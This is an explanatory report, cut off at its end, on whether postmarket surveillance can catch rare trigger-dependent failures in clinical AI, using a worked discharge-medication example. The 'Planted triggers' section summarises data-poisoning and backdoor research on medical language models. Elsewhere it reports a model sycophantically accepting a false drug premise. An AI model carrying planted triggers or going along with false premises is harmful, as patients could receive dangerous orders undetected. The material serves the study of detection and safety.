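# Can postmarket surveillance catch rare triggered failures in clinical AI?

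## What are postmarket surveillance and triggered failure?

Postmarket surveillance is monitoring a medical product for harm and poor performance after it is in use. It covers drugs and devices such as pacemakers and hip implants, and it now has to cover clinical AI, which is software that has learned from data to read scans, estimate a patient's risk, or draft notes and orders. In August 2026, MedTech Dive, a trade news outlet, reported that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI.

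A triggered failure is a harmful output that is common when a particular condition, the trigger, is present and rare otherwise. The trigger might be an unusual pair of drugs, a scanner setting, a phrase in a doctor's note, or a string of text that an attacker has trained the model to react to. The failure is hard to find because the system can perform very well without the trigger, so the failure barely changes average performance across all patients.

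### From testing to use

FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) describes the life of an AI product as a cycle. Developers plan the system, gather data, build and tune the model, and check its accuracy. Once the product is in a clinic, somebody has to maintain it and assess how well it performs under real conditions. Premarket validation is the testing done before the product is authorised or used.

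How closely the FDA reviews that testing depends on risk. High-risk devices need premarket approval. Devices of low to moderate risk take the 510(k) route if a comparable device is legally on the market, and the De Novo route if not. The lowest-risk devices mostly skip premarket review. Some clinical AI, such as software for hospital administration or staff training, is not legally a medical device, and the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for certain lower-risk products. The agency does intend to oversee software that analyses an individual patient and gives a clinician specific directions for treatment.

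The rules for generative AI, meaning models that produce text or images, are still unsettled. In August 2026 the FDA suggested benchmark tests and then clinical confirmation before a device reaches patients, followed by monitoring in proportion to its risk. The agency describes its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, as neither draft nor final guidance.

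According to FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), developers evaluate many AI devices mainly on data from past cases or on fixed benchmarks, and these methods are not designed to predict how a device will behave as clinical conditions change. Postmarket surveillance therefore has to catch the failures that these evaluations miss.

### Passive and active surveillance

Surveillance has two jobs, as an archived FDA page describes them: to reveal adverse events that nobody foresaw, and to establish the actual rate of the ones that people did foresee. (The term has a narrow legal sense as well, for studies that the FDA can order a manufacturer to carry out on a particular device. National Academies' *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) keeps the two senses apart by calling the broad one "postmarketing surveillance". The broad sense is the one that matters here.)

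Passive surveillance relies on people to report problems. A nurse, patient, hospital or manufacturer notices that something went wrong, connects it with the product, and files an adverse-event report. In the United States, reports about devices go into a public FDA database called MAUDE. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed this system in *FDA Has Begun Building an Active Postmarket Surveillance System* (2024). GAO reported that the FDA considers passive reporting inadequate on its own, because reports come in late and incomplete and many events are never reported.

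Reports also lack a denominator, the number of times anyone used the product. Ten reports are a much higher rate of reports for a device used a thousand times than for one used ten million times, but the database does not distinguish the two. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found that two products accounted for most of the AI reports they studied, but they could not tell whether those products were worse than others or had more diligent manufacturers.

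Active surveillance collects and analyses data on use and outcomes without waiting for complaints. The data come from health records, billing claims, pharmacy data and registries. GAO gives the example of Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, which has used registries and health records to spot implants that surgeons have to revise more often than expected. Comparing many patients can produce a signal even if no individual surgeon suspects the implant. A signal is a pattern in the data that suggests a new risk and deserves investigation.

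Congress told the FDA to build an active surveillance system for drugs in 2007 and extended the order to devices in 2012. Progress on devices was slow. By July 2024 the agency had a coordinating centre, a data network and a plan to start monitoring two devices by the end of that year. One obstacle was that health records and claims often leave out the code that identifies which device a patient received. The same gap would be serious for software, because an analyst who cannot see which patients an AI system handled, or which version handled them, cannot compare them with other patients.

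Another form of active surveillance for AI is performance monitoring, in which someone periodically scores the system's outputs against labelled cases, meaning cases with an established right answer. The key property of any surveillance method is its sensitivity, the chance that it detects a real problem within a stated time.

### Two numbers define the problem

This report uses a fictional example, with invented numbers, of an AI assistant that drafts discharge medication orders, the lists of drugs patients go home with. The numbers stay the same in every section so that different kinds of surveillance can be compared on the same problem. The assistant writes 1,000,000 drafts a year across 200 hospitals. A trigger occurs in 1 draft in 10,000, and when it does, the draft is harmful 80% of the time. Without the trigger, the assistant still makes ordinary mistakes, at a background error rate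 of 0.5%.

The yearly count of triggered failures follows from multiplying:

1,000,000 drafts × 1/10,000 × 0.8 = 80 triggered failures a year

The assistant makes about 5,000 background errors a year, so triggered failures make up fewer than 1 in 60 of all its errors. But a patient whose draft contains the trigger faces a risk 160 times the background rate.

The rate of harmful drafts is how often the trigger occurs multiplied by how often the system fails when it does. The two factors matter separately because quite different problems can produce the same rate. Each row below gives 80 harmful drafts in a million.

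| Share of drafts with the condition | Such drafts a year | Harmful when the condition is present | Harmful drafts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 0.8% | 80 |
| All of them | 1,000,000 | 0.008% | 80 |

The top row shows a specific defect that is easy to work around once someone knows the trigger, because a pharmacist can write those 100 drafts a year and the assistant can write the rest. A suspected trigger is also easy to check. Of ten test drafts that contain it, about eight should be harmful, compared with 0.05 expected at the background rate. In the middle row, rerouting would take the assistant away from 10,000 patients to prevent 80 harmful drafts, and ten test drafts would probably include no harmful ones. The bottom row shows slight general unreliability rather than a triggered failure, so there is no condition to look for. A surveillance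 system could not distinguish these three cases from the total of 80 harmful drafts alone.

A doctor or pharmacist may correct a harmful draft before it harms a patient. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) traces the path from a flaw in an AI system, through its output and the clinician's response, to what happens to the patient, and cites a case where one step did not always lead to the next. Reviewers at 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics found actively harmful language-model recommendations in 115 of 1,469 encounters. Of those recommendations, 67 reached the final documentation. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days. So 80 triggered failures a year would injure at most 80 patients, and probably far fewer. By preventing injuries, corrections also remove some of the events that would prompt a report.

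### Where triggers come from

Some triggers are accidental, such as a subgroup of patients, a device setting or a way of wording things that the system happens to handle badly. Conventional medical software has long had this problem. FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) explains that a program follows different paths for different inputs, and that a defect on a seldom-used path can stay hidden until long after the product goes on sale. A neural network does not have separate paths that a programmer could list, but its response to a rare input can be just as untested.

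*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes a clear case of triggered failure in rule-based software, which is not AI but fails in the same way. Several organisations had an alert that prompted doctors to consider a beta-blocker for certain heart patients. The software checked whether the patient was already on one, using a list of drugs that included timolol. Timolol also comes as eye drops for glaucoma, which are no substitute for a systemic beta-blocker. The alert therefore failed to appear for heart patients who used the drops and took no other beta-blocker, though it worked for everyone else.

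Other triggers appear when something around the system changes: a new software version, a new code in a database, a new way of filling in a form. Wright and colleagues have an example of this too. An alert suggested treatment for smokers who were not yet receiving any, and its list of treatments included varenicline, then available only as a pill to help people stop smoking. In 2021 the FDA approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. The spray entered the drug database, from there it passed automatically into the list, and the alert stopped firing for smokers with dry eyes who were using it. Nobody had touched the alert. One of the paper's authors discovered the fault because he happened to see a Facebook advertisement for the spray and thought to check. (Alerts that fired when they shouldn't were easier to find, since annoyed users left comments. A missing alert annoys nobody.)

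Changes of this sort are routine. The FDA reviewed 242 device recalls from 1992 to 1998 that were caused by software failures, and traced 192 of them to defects introduced by changes made after the product's first release. Those figures are old, but AI products change too. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received software-version updates.

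Triggers can also be planted deliberately, in which case they are called backdoors. An attacker adds examples to the training data that pair a chosen phrase or pattern with a chosen wrong answer, and the model learns this exception along with its normal task. According to Apostol Vassilev's 2025 slides for the US standards institute NIST, tampering with roughly 0.001% of the training data can be enough to induce failures. Backdoors are harder to monitor than accidental triggers because the attacker can influence both of the numbers above. The attacker can pick a trigger that no test set contains, and may be able to decide when it appears. A year of clean records is therefore weak evidence about the next year, though it would be more informative if the trigger were accidental and the population stable.

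### Drift and random error

Most current discussion of monitoring clinical AI is about drift, a change over time in the cases a system receives or in how well it performs on them. Babic and colleagues distinguish covariate shift, where the mix of patients changes (for example, a hospital starts to admit older people), from concept drift, where the relationship between patients' characteristics and the right answer changes. Either can reduce performance across a broad range of patients. A triggered failure does not require drift, since it can be present on the first day and remain unchanged for years.

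A trigger created by an update could strictly be called drift, since performance has changed over time. In practice, the difference is that triggered failures are concentrated in a small set of cases. In the running example, a software update that created the trigger would raise the overall error rate from 0.5% to about 0.508%, and the entire increase would fall on 100 drafts out of a million. Drift can also make an existing trigger occur more often. If prescribing habits shifted so that the dangerous combination appeared in 1 draft in 1,000, the assistant would produce 800 triggered failures a year instead of 80, with no change in the model.

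Random errors are mistakes with no identifiable common cause. Generative systems add to them because they can give different outputs for the same input. A random error in one patient's draft is little help in predicting errors in the next patient's, whereas a triggered failure is likely to recur whenever its trigger does. A person can't tell from a single bad draft which of the two it is, and would need to see a second case as well.

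### What a single hospital sees

Suppose the 200 hospitals are the same size and the trigger is equally likely to turn up at any of them. Each hospital then gets 5,000 drafts a year. Of those, about 25 contain a background error, and the expected number with a triggered failure is 0.4 (80 divided by 200).

For rare, independent events, the Poisson distribution converts an average into probabilities. The chance that a hospital has no triggered failures in a year is e^(−0.4), or 67%, and the chance of exactly one is 0.4 × e^(−0.4), or 27%. That leaves a 33% chance of at least one and a 6% chance of two or more. In a typical year, about 134 hospitals nationwide have none, 54 have one, and only 12 have a repeat that their staff could in principle connect to the first. A hospital that starts counting today will wait five years on average for its second case, and by then it will also have had well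 over a hundred ordinary errors.

The running example assumes that triggered failures are spread evenly across hospitals, which makes them harder to detect from inside any one hospital. If the trigger were instead a drug combination that only ten transplant centres prescribe, each centre would see about eight triggered failures a year, and an attentive pharmacist might well notice.

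## Why does premarket testing miss rare triggered failures?

A premarket test covers a sample of the cases that arise in use, and a sample of ordinary size will probably not include a rare trigger. If the developer of the discharge assistant tested it on 5,000 drafts, as many as one hospital produces in a year, the test would have the same 33% chance as that year of use of containing at least one triggered failure.

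### How many test cases would be enough?

Statisticians have a shortcut, the rule of three, for tests in which nothing goes wrong. If n cases show no failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. To see why, call the true rate p. Each case passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent cases all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

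(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

If the 5,000-draft test turns up no triggered failures, the bound is 3/5,000, or 0.06%. The actual rate is 0.008%, so a clean result would be compatible even with a defect seven times as common. By the same formula, the developer would need to test 3 ÷ 0.00008, or 37,500, drafts for a 95% chance of at least one triggered failure. At five minutes a draft, checking them would take a pharmacist over 3,000 hours, but a large company could pay for that.

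A larger premarket test might not help, because the sample-size rule assumes that test cases come from the same mix as real use. Suppose only ten transplant centres prescribe the drug combination that triggers the failure, and none of them supplied test data. A million drafts from other hospitals would contain no triggers.

The rule also assumes that someone recognises the failure as a distinct kind. The 5,000-draft test will produce about 25 ordinary errors, and chance alone moves that count up or down by about 5. One triggered failure makes it 26, which lowers the measured accuracy from 99.50% to 99.48%, a change nobody would investigate. Reading all 26 bad drafts wouldn't help much, since every patient is unusual in some way. A patient on eleven drugs has 55 different pairs of drugs, plus diagnoses, lab results and whatever the doctor typed, and a tester can't tell from a single case which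 feature mattered or whether any did. Two bad drafts that share a rare pair are a much better clue, but a test needs about 59,000 drafts for a 95% chance of including at least two triggered failures, and the tester would then have about 300 ordinary errors to read as well.

A tester who knows the trigger needs only two test cases instead of 37,500. Each draft that contains the trigger has an 80% chance of being harmful, so two such drafts have a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) of exposing the problem.

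A tester could try every pair of drugs. A hospital that stocks 1,000 drugs has 499,500 possible pairs, so testing each pair in two drafts would take almost a million drafts, as many as the assistant writes in a year. Putting eleven drugs in each draft would cut this to about 18,000 drafts at best, which is feasible and might well be worth doing. But these tests would not find failures triggered by a phrase in a note or an odd lab value, and if the trigger is a combination of three drugs, there are more than 166 million combinations to test.

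### How much testing do authorised devices get?

Published evidence suggests that many real tests are much smaller than 5,000 cases. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, read the FDA's decision summaries for 691 AI devices cleared by July 2023. They found no sample size in 368 of them. Among the rest, the median was 300, and the middle half ranged from 135 to 700. (They call this the training sample in the abstract and just the sample in the results, so it may not always be the number of test cases.) If 300 is roughly the size of a typical test, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate even when no failures are seen. That is 125 times the rate of triggered failures in the running example, and a test of 300 drafts would have about a 2% chance of containing one. Large samples are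 possible, since the biggest in the set had 374,160 participants.

*FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*, a 2026 review, found that 22.8% of the orthopaedic devices reached the market with no clinical testing in their summaries. The makers of these devices relied on similarity to a device already on sale. Another 68.6% of devices reported an analysis of past cases, and 8.6% reported a formal clinical trial.

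Evidence that devices improve patients' health is rarer still. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials and publications linked to every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They found registered trials for 34 of the 1,357 devices. Only three had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or ability to function. Most of the others measured diagnostic accuracy. The search for trials relied on links in the FDA's summaries, so it would have missed any that weren't linked there. They also point out that a lack of published evidence doesn't prove that the FDA's review was poor. Still, a more thorough search would have to find many more trials to change this conclusion.

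More outcome trials would do little to solve the problem of triggered failures. A trial measures whether a device helps on average, and 25 of the 34 trials enrolled 500 people or fewer. A trial with 500 patients has about a 4% chance of including at least one triggered failure. A trial ten times that size would only return the developer to a 33% chance.

Trials can also miss rare failures because of whom they exclude. Abulibdeh and colleagues found that 42% of the cardiovascular trials excluded pregnant women and almost all excluded children. A trial with those exclusions cannot find a failure triggered by something about pregnancy or childhood, however many people it enrolls.

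### Accidental triggers

Researchers have found accidental triggers mainly by guessing which features might make a system fail, then comparing its answers with and without them. In an early example from medical imaging, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described hidden stratification in 2020, in which a model does well on a disease overall but badly on an unlabelled subgroup. In a widely used set of chest X-rays, many of the patients with pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, already had a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat it. A model trained on these images did worse on patients without a drain, who are the people still waiting for a diagnosis, and its overall score didn't reveal the gap.

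A more recent case, in a product already in public use, comes very close to the definition of a triggered failure. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises consumers on how urgently they need care, in January 2026. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 short patient descriptions and submitted each in 16 variants. One described a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner offering a crisis line appeared in all 16 runs when the description contained only symptoms and history, but in none of 16 when the researchers added normal lab results.

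Normal blood tests are irrelevant to whether someone needs a crisis line. But across the whole study, adding objective findings such as lab values and vital signs raised the accuracy of the product's advice from 54.6% to 77.9%. An evaluator who looked only at the average accuracy would have concluded that lab results make the product safer.

The lab results can't be the whole explanation. In a wider set of 14 descriptions of suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared for only 4, and it never appeared in 160 runs of the other 10. It was more reliable for a patient who had no method in mind than for patients who had one, which is the reverse of what a clinician would want. The researchers established that the safeguard fails under particular conditions, but they could only partly identify those conditions.

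The choice of test cases also made a big difference to how the product handled emergencies. In 33 of 64 responses to emergency cases, its advice was to seek care within a day or two instead of going to an emergency department. Of those 33, 28 concerned a severe asthma attack. But in 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, the product never underestimated the urgency. If the researchers had included only those textbook emergencies, it would have had a perfect record. (The patients were invented, and the product had to pick one of four urgency levels, so its performance with real users could be better or worse.)

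Wording can change a model's answer too. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, gave five language models and ten physicians the same patient descriptions and asked whether each patient could manage at home, needed to see someone in person, or needed a test or referral. The researchers then swapped or removed the patient's gender, or made the language more colourful or more uncertain. On the original descriptions, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. Colourful language alone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10 percentage points.

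GPT-4o did the rewriting and may have changed the medical content, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis on only those cases where most physicians gave the same answer before and after. Averaged over all four kinds of rewriting, GPT-4o then lost 3.6 points, while two other models lost 13 and 14. Google's MedGemma, which had the lowest accuracy on the original descriptions, lost only 1.3. A buyer comparing these models' scores on clean test cases would have learned little about which ones were stable.

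These models are old by late 2026 standards, so the exact losses may not carry over to current models. The failures are also milder and more widespread than the one in the running example. Many patients write colourfully, and this made a wrong answer somewhat more likely. That matches the middle row of the earlier table, where a common condition slightly raises the risk.

Drug names have produced similar results. In a 2025 study, *When helpfulness backfires*, researchers sent models requests that made sense only if a drug's brand and generic names referred to different drugs. The models could match the names almost perfectly when asked to, but GPT-4o went along with the false premise in all 50 cases. It would have earned top marks on a test of drug knowledge, because the failure appeared only when the request assumed the wrong answer.

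*Detecting Misspelled Drug Names Using Transformer-Based Language Models*, a 2026 study, shows how much results can depend on the choice of test set. On names from RxNorm, a standard US drug vocabulary, two specialised models did about as well on brand names as on generic names, or only slightly worse. On names outside that vocabulary, the odds of a correct answer for brand names were about half those for generic names with one model and about a third with the other. A developer who tested only on RxNorm names would have had little reason to worry about brand names.

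In all these cases, a researcher had thought of the trigger, and it was common enough to study. No one has a comparable method for finding triggers that nobody suspects. Few people would have thought to test the timolol eye drops that silenced the heart-drug alert described earlier. The triggers in the literature are the easy ones to find, so using them to estimate how common accidental triggers are would be a mistake.

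### Planted triggers

Most research on planted triggers concerns data poisoning, which is tampering with a model's training data. Poisoning can also make a model worse at a whole subject without creating a trigger, so anyone who asks about that subject can get bad answers.

The best-known medical study is of the second kind. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber and colleagues simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular collection of training text. Replacing just 0.001% of the training tokens (word fragments) with medical misinformation made models more likely to produce harmful medical text. The poisoned models were indistinguishable from clean ones on standard benchmarks, according to the summary in *Poisoning the Genome* (Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026).

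In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared versions of GPT-4o given extra training on clean or poisoned answers about prescribing. The clean version suggested dangerous drug combinations for 0.5% of patient notes and the poisoned version for 60.2%. Their scores on three benchmarks of medical questions differed much less, at 80.8%, 73.1% and 67.7% for the clean version and 80.2%, 71.7% and 61.2% for the poisoned version.

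The last of those gaps is about three standard errors, which is probably too large to be chance, but it wouldn't have revealed the attack. Another clean model, trained to recommend diagnostic tests, scored 61.6% on the same benchmark, so 61% looks ordinary. A test that asked for prescriptions would have exposed this model almost at once. With a failure rate of 60%, four patient notes give a 97% chance of seeing at least one dangerous combination. The benchmarks missed the problem because they contained the wrong questions, and a tester can add the right ones.

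A true trigger is harder to catch in testing, because even the right kind of question gets a good answer unless the trigger is present. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, to measure how much poisoned text it takes to create a trigger. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

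Without the trigger, the models wrote normally. In further experiments, they also mostly behaved normally when given phrases that resembled the trigger, so a tester who guessed a phrase close to the trigger would probably have seen nothing wrong.

The researchers chose gibberish as the planted behaviour in the main experiment because it is easy to measure, but a doctor would spot it immediately. The experiment doesn't show whether the same number of documents could plant a subtle prescribing error. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a planted trigger, but developers can't rely on this. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites research from Anthropic in which planted behaviour survived all the main kinds of safety training. A hospital that adapts a compromised model for its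 own use may therefore keep the trigger.

Koilakos and colleagues found true triggers in a medical neighbourhood, though not yet in the clinic. They worked with models that learn from DNA sequences, which researchers hope to use for interpreting patients' genetic variants. In one of the models, a short trigger sequence set off the planted output in 50 contexts out of 50. On sequences without the trigger, the poisoned and clean models performed almost identically. These triggers were less exact than the ones in text: after a change to a single letter of the trigger, the planted output still appeared between 26% and 86% of the time, depending on the model and the trigger. That gives a tester a somewhat larger target to hit by luck. (Some tools search a model directly for planted triggers, so they don't depend on hitting one with a test case.)

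In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 41 security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a health care AI system, usually with a success rate of at least 60%. They estimate that detecting such an attack would commonly take 6 to 12 months, and years in some settings. The sample counts and success rates come from experiments, but the detection times are the researchers' judgement about eight hypothetical attacks on systems ranging from X-ray reading to organ allocation. The paper states that these are projections, not documented incidents. Koilakos and colleagues repeat the estimate of 6 to 12 months, but this adds no evidence for it.

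None of these studies reports a planted trigger in a clinical product in use, so the case for worrying about planted triggers rests on laboratory work. Accidental triggers, however, have already been found in hospital software and in a consumer product. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that no clinical product contains a planted trigger, since the usual tests would miss one and regulators rarely require developers to test for attacks.

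### Can a small test forecast a rare failure?

Testers may be able to predict a rare failure without seeing it. Engineers estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river records by looking at how the highest readings are spaced. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to language models.

Instead of marking each test prompt as a pass or a fail, they estimate p, the probability that the model gives a bad answer to that prompt. A prompt that passes once might still fail one time in 200. They convert p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. The statistics of extreme values suggest that, among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of this share falls roughly in a straight line:

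log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The method fits the line log S(ψ) = aψ + b to the ten highest test scores and extends it to higher scores. Here S(ψ) is the fraction of prompts that score above ψ. The riskiest of n prompts in real use should score about ψ = −(log n + b)/a, where S(ψ) = 1/n. A test of 1,000 prompts can therefore yield a forecast for 100,000.

This works surprisingly well. Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000 in experiments on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across a wider range of test sizes, the figure was 72%, and the forecasts were too low about a third of the time. Such forecasts would be valuable to a developer who wants to know how bad the assistant's ordinary errors could get.

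But the line describes only the kinds of prompt that are in the test. In the running example, a test of 5,000 drafts has a 61% chance of containing no draft with the trigger. If it contains none, the ten riskiest drafts will all be ordinary ones, perhaps for patients with poor kidney function or long drug lists. Their scores may accurately predict the risk for the next such patient, but they contain no information about a drug combination that appears in none of them. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail. They also assume that prompts in real use come from the same distribution as the test, and an attacker who decides when a trigger appears can break that assumption.

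In the other 39% of tests, at least one draft contains the trigger. If the tester has the assistant write that draft ten times, about eight versions will be harmful, whereas most random errors would not recur on a second try. Rerunning every failed draft would be an easy way to shorten the list of possible triggered failures. It would not reduce the list to one, because some ordinary cases are hard and the assistant will get them wrong every time.

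Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecasting method where it was likely to perform poorly. They showed mathematically that forecasts are too low when real use includes a rare, risky kind of input that the test lacks. They then tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, using the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, by a factor of about 60 in one example they chose to illustrate a large error.

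Their remedy is to train the model until its worst behaviour follows the line, rather than to change the forecast. In two artificial settings, a password game and a simple maze with traps, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. The improvement on the toxic prompts was smaller, typically a factor of about 3. This training seems unlikely to help with an unknown trigger, because it can correct only the forecast errors that appear on its own inputs, and a developer whose inputs included the trigger would already be close to finding it.

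Another approach estimates the probability of rare events in stages. A one-in-10,000 event can be split into four steps that each have a one-in-ten chance: find the worst tenth of cases, search near those for the worst tenth again, and so on. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this technique to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, sometimes with as few as 200 evaluations. The method suits length because a fairly long answer is a step towards a very long one. A trigger may offer no such steps. If two drugs are dangerous only together, drafts with one of them look safe, so nothing in the results indicates that the search is getting closer to the pair. The probabilities also refer to artificial prompts that the researchers generated, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as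 rates in real use.

Rare failures on a given prompt, however, are becoming quite easy to measure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how to measure them with far fewer samples, by drawing answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correcting for the difference. A pharmacist who suspected a particular drug combination could use this method to find out how dangerous the assistant's drafts for it were, even if the failure rate were much lower than 80%. But the pharmacist would have to start with a prompt about that combination, and nobody has a reason to choose that prompt before the product goes on sale.

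## What do existing reports on clinical AI contain?

An adverse-event report can give someone a reason to test a particular input. For example, if a report names the two drugs a patient was taking when the assistant drafted a dangerous order, a pharmacist can test that pair directly. To recreate the case, the pharmacist needs the report to include the input the system received, the software version, the settings and the output.

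### What the law requires people to report

The US reporting rules for medical devices are in Part 803 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A manufacturer must report to the FDA within 30 calendar days of learning, from any source, that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies if the device malfunctioned and a recurrence would be likely to cause a death or serious injury (eCFR, *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*). Events that need urgent action to protect public health have a five-day deadline.

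According to rapath's unofficial summary, *21 CFR Part 803*, an injury is serious if it threatens life, causes permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. A malfunction is a device's failure to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended.

Importers must also report certain malfunctions to the manufacturer within 30 days, according to the eCFR. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but not malfunctions that hurt nobody. Doctors, nurses, patients and carers can report voluntarily. More than 95% of reports in MAUDE come from manufacturers, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. The FDA therefore usually receives a clinician's account of what went wrong in the manufacturer's words.

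*21 C.F.R. Subpart B* also exempts an event from reporting if a person qualified to make a medical judgement, such as a doctor, nurse or biomedical engineer, would reasonably conclude that the device did not contribute to the harm, or that a malfunction would be unlikely to cause serious harm if it recurred.

These rules fit triggered failures badly. Suppose the discharge assistant drafts an order for a dangerous pair of drugs and a pharmacist strikes it out. Nobody is hurt, so the hospital has no duty to report. If the pharmacist tells the manufacturer anyway, the company has to decide whether this was a malfunction that would be likely to cause serious injury if it recurred. The assistant gets 0.5% of ordinary drafts wrong, so the company could argue that an occasional bad draft is within specification, especially if its instructions require a pharmacist to check every order. That argument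 would be much weaker if the company knew that drafts with these two drugs are harmful 80% of the time. So the company's duty to report the first case may depend on whether a trigger exists, which nobody can tell from that case alone.

Part 803 also applies only to products that are legally medical devices. If the FDA did not regard the assistant as a device, the manufacturer would have no duty under these rules even after a death.

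### MAUDE's replacement

In 2026, the FDA set out to replace MAUDE with the FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single platform for reports on everything it regulates. The agency launched AEMS on 11 March, according to RAPS's *FDA consolidates adverse events reporting systems*, and planned to move device reports into it in May. It also planned to publish reports in real time instead of quarterly. The agency had been processing about 6 million reports a year across seven databases.

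Faster publication would help an analyst who has seen one suspicious case and is waiting for a second. The FDA announced changes to how people search and read reports, but no new questions for the people who file them.

The FDA can publish adverse event reports only after it receives them, and manufacturers file some of them late. HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* summarises a study of about 4.4 million device reports from September 2019 to December 2022. Manufacturers filed 71% of them within 30 days of learning of the event and 13.6% later than that, mostly after more than six months. The other 15.5% had missing or invalid data, so their timing is unknown. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* adds that, among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those for high-risk devices were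 late, compared with 6.9% for low-risk devices.

Each report has codes for the type of problem, but they are too broad to isolate an AI failure. None of the 40 most common codes in reports received between late April and late August 2026 mentions AI, according to openFDA, the FDA's public data service. Reporters chose "Computer Software Problem" 11,850 times, and 15,295 times they chose a code meaning that no appropriate term was available.

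A harmful draft from the assistant would probably fall under the code "Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise Result or Readings", which has 156,996 reports. In those four months the assistant would produce about 26 triggered failures. Even if every one led to a report, they would make up about 1 in 6,000 reports under that code.

### What reports on AI devices contain

Babic and colleagues analysed MAUDE reports on AI devices. Their dataset covers 823 devices and 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. By the end of that period, the FDA was receiving more than a million device reports a year, so AI devices account for a tiny share of the reports.

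The reports are also concentrated on a few products. According to the paper, more than 98% of them concern fewer than five devices, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. That is hard to reconcile with a table in the same paper, in which the four most-reported product types account for 776 of the 943 reports (82%). By either figure, the database contains almost no reports on the great majority of AI devices.

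The largest group, 319 reports, concerns a bioMérieux system that identifies microbes by comparing test results with a library of known profiles. Most of these reports describe a misidentified microbe, and many of the errors seem to come from limits in the library. Such errors resemble triggered failures, because a microbe that the library covers poorly could be misidentified almost every time it appears. A reader can identify the trigger if the report's narrative names the true organism.

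Another 275 reports concern DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor, mainly its incorrect readings. Some of these readings were due to user error, such as when one person used an expired cartridge of test strips.

The number of reports and the official category are both poor guides to how dangerous a fault is. Reporters classed 857 of the 943 events (91%) as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths. Both people who died had used the glucose monitor, but in each case a spouse contacted the company and nothing indicated that the monitor was involved. A system for watching patients' heart rhythms remotely had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send an emergency alert to the right people.

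Basic information is often missing, more so than for other devices:

| Missing information | AI device reports | All device reports |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

(The paper's own counts for the second row, 610 of 943, come to 65%. That is still well above the figure for all devices.)

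The missing locations matter most for a triggered failure. If only ten transplant centres prescribe the dangerous drug combination, a list of the hospitals that reported problems would be a strong clue. Dates matter too, because a run of failures that starts the week after a software update suggests the update caused them. Manufacturers can't always fill the gaps later. DarioHealth wrote in one report that the user had refused to troubleshoot, and another report on the monitor says the user never replied to several attempts at contact.

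### Who made the mistake?

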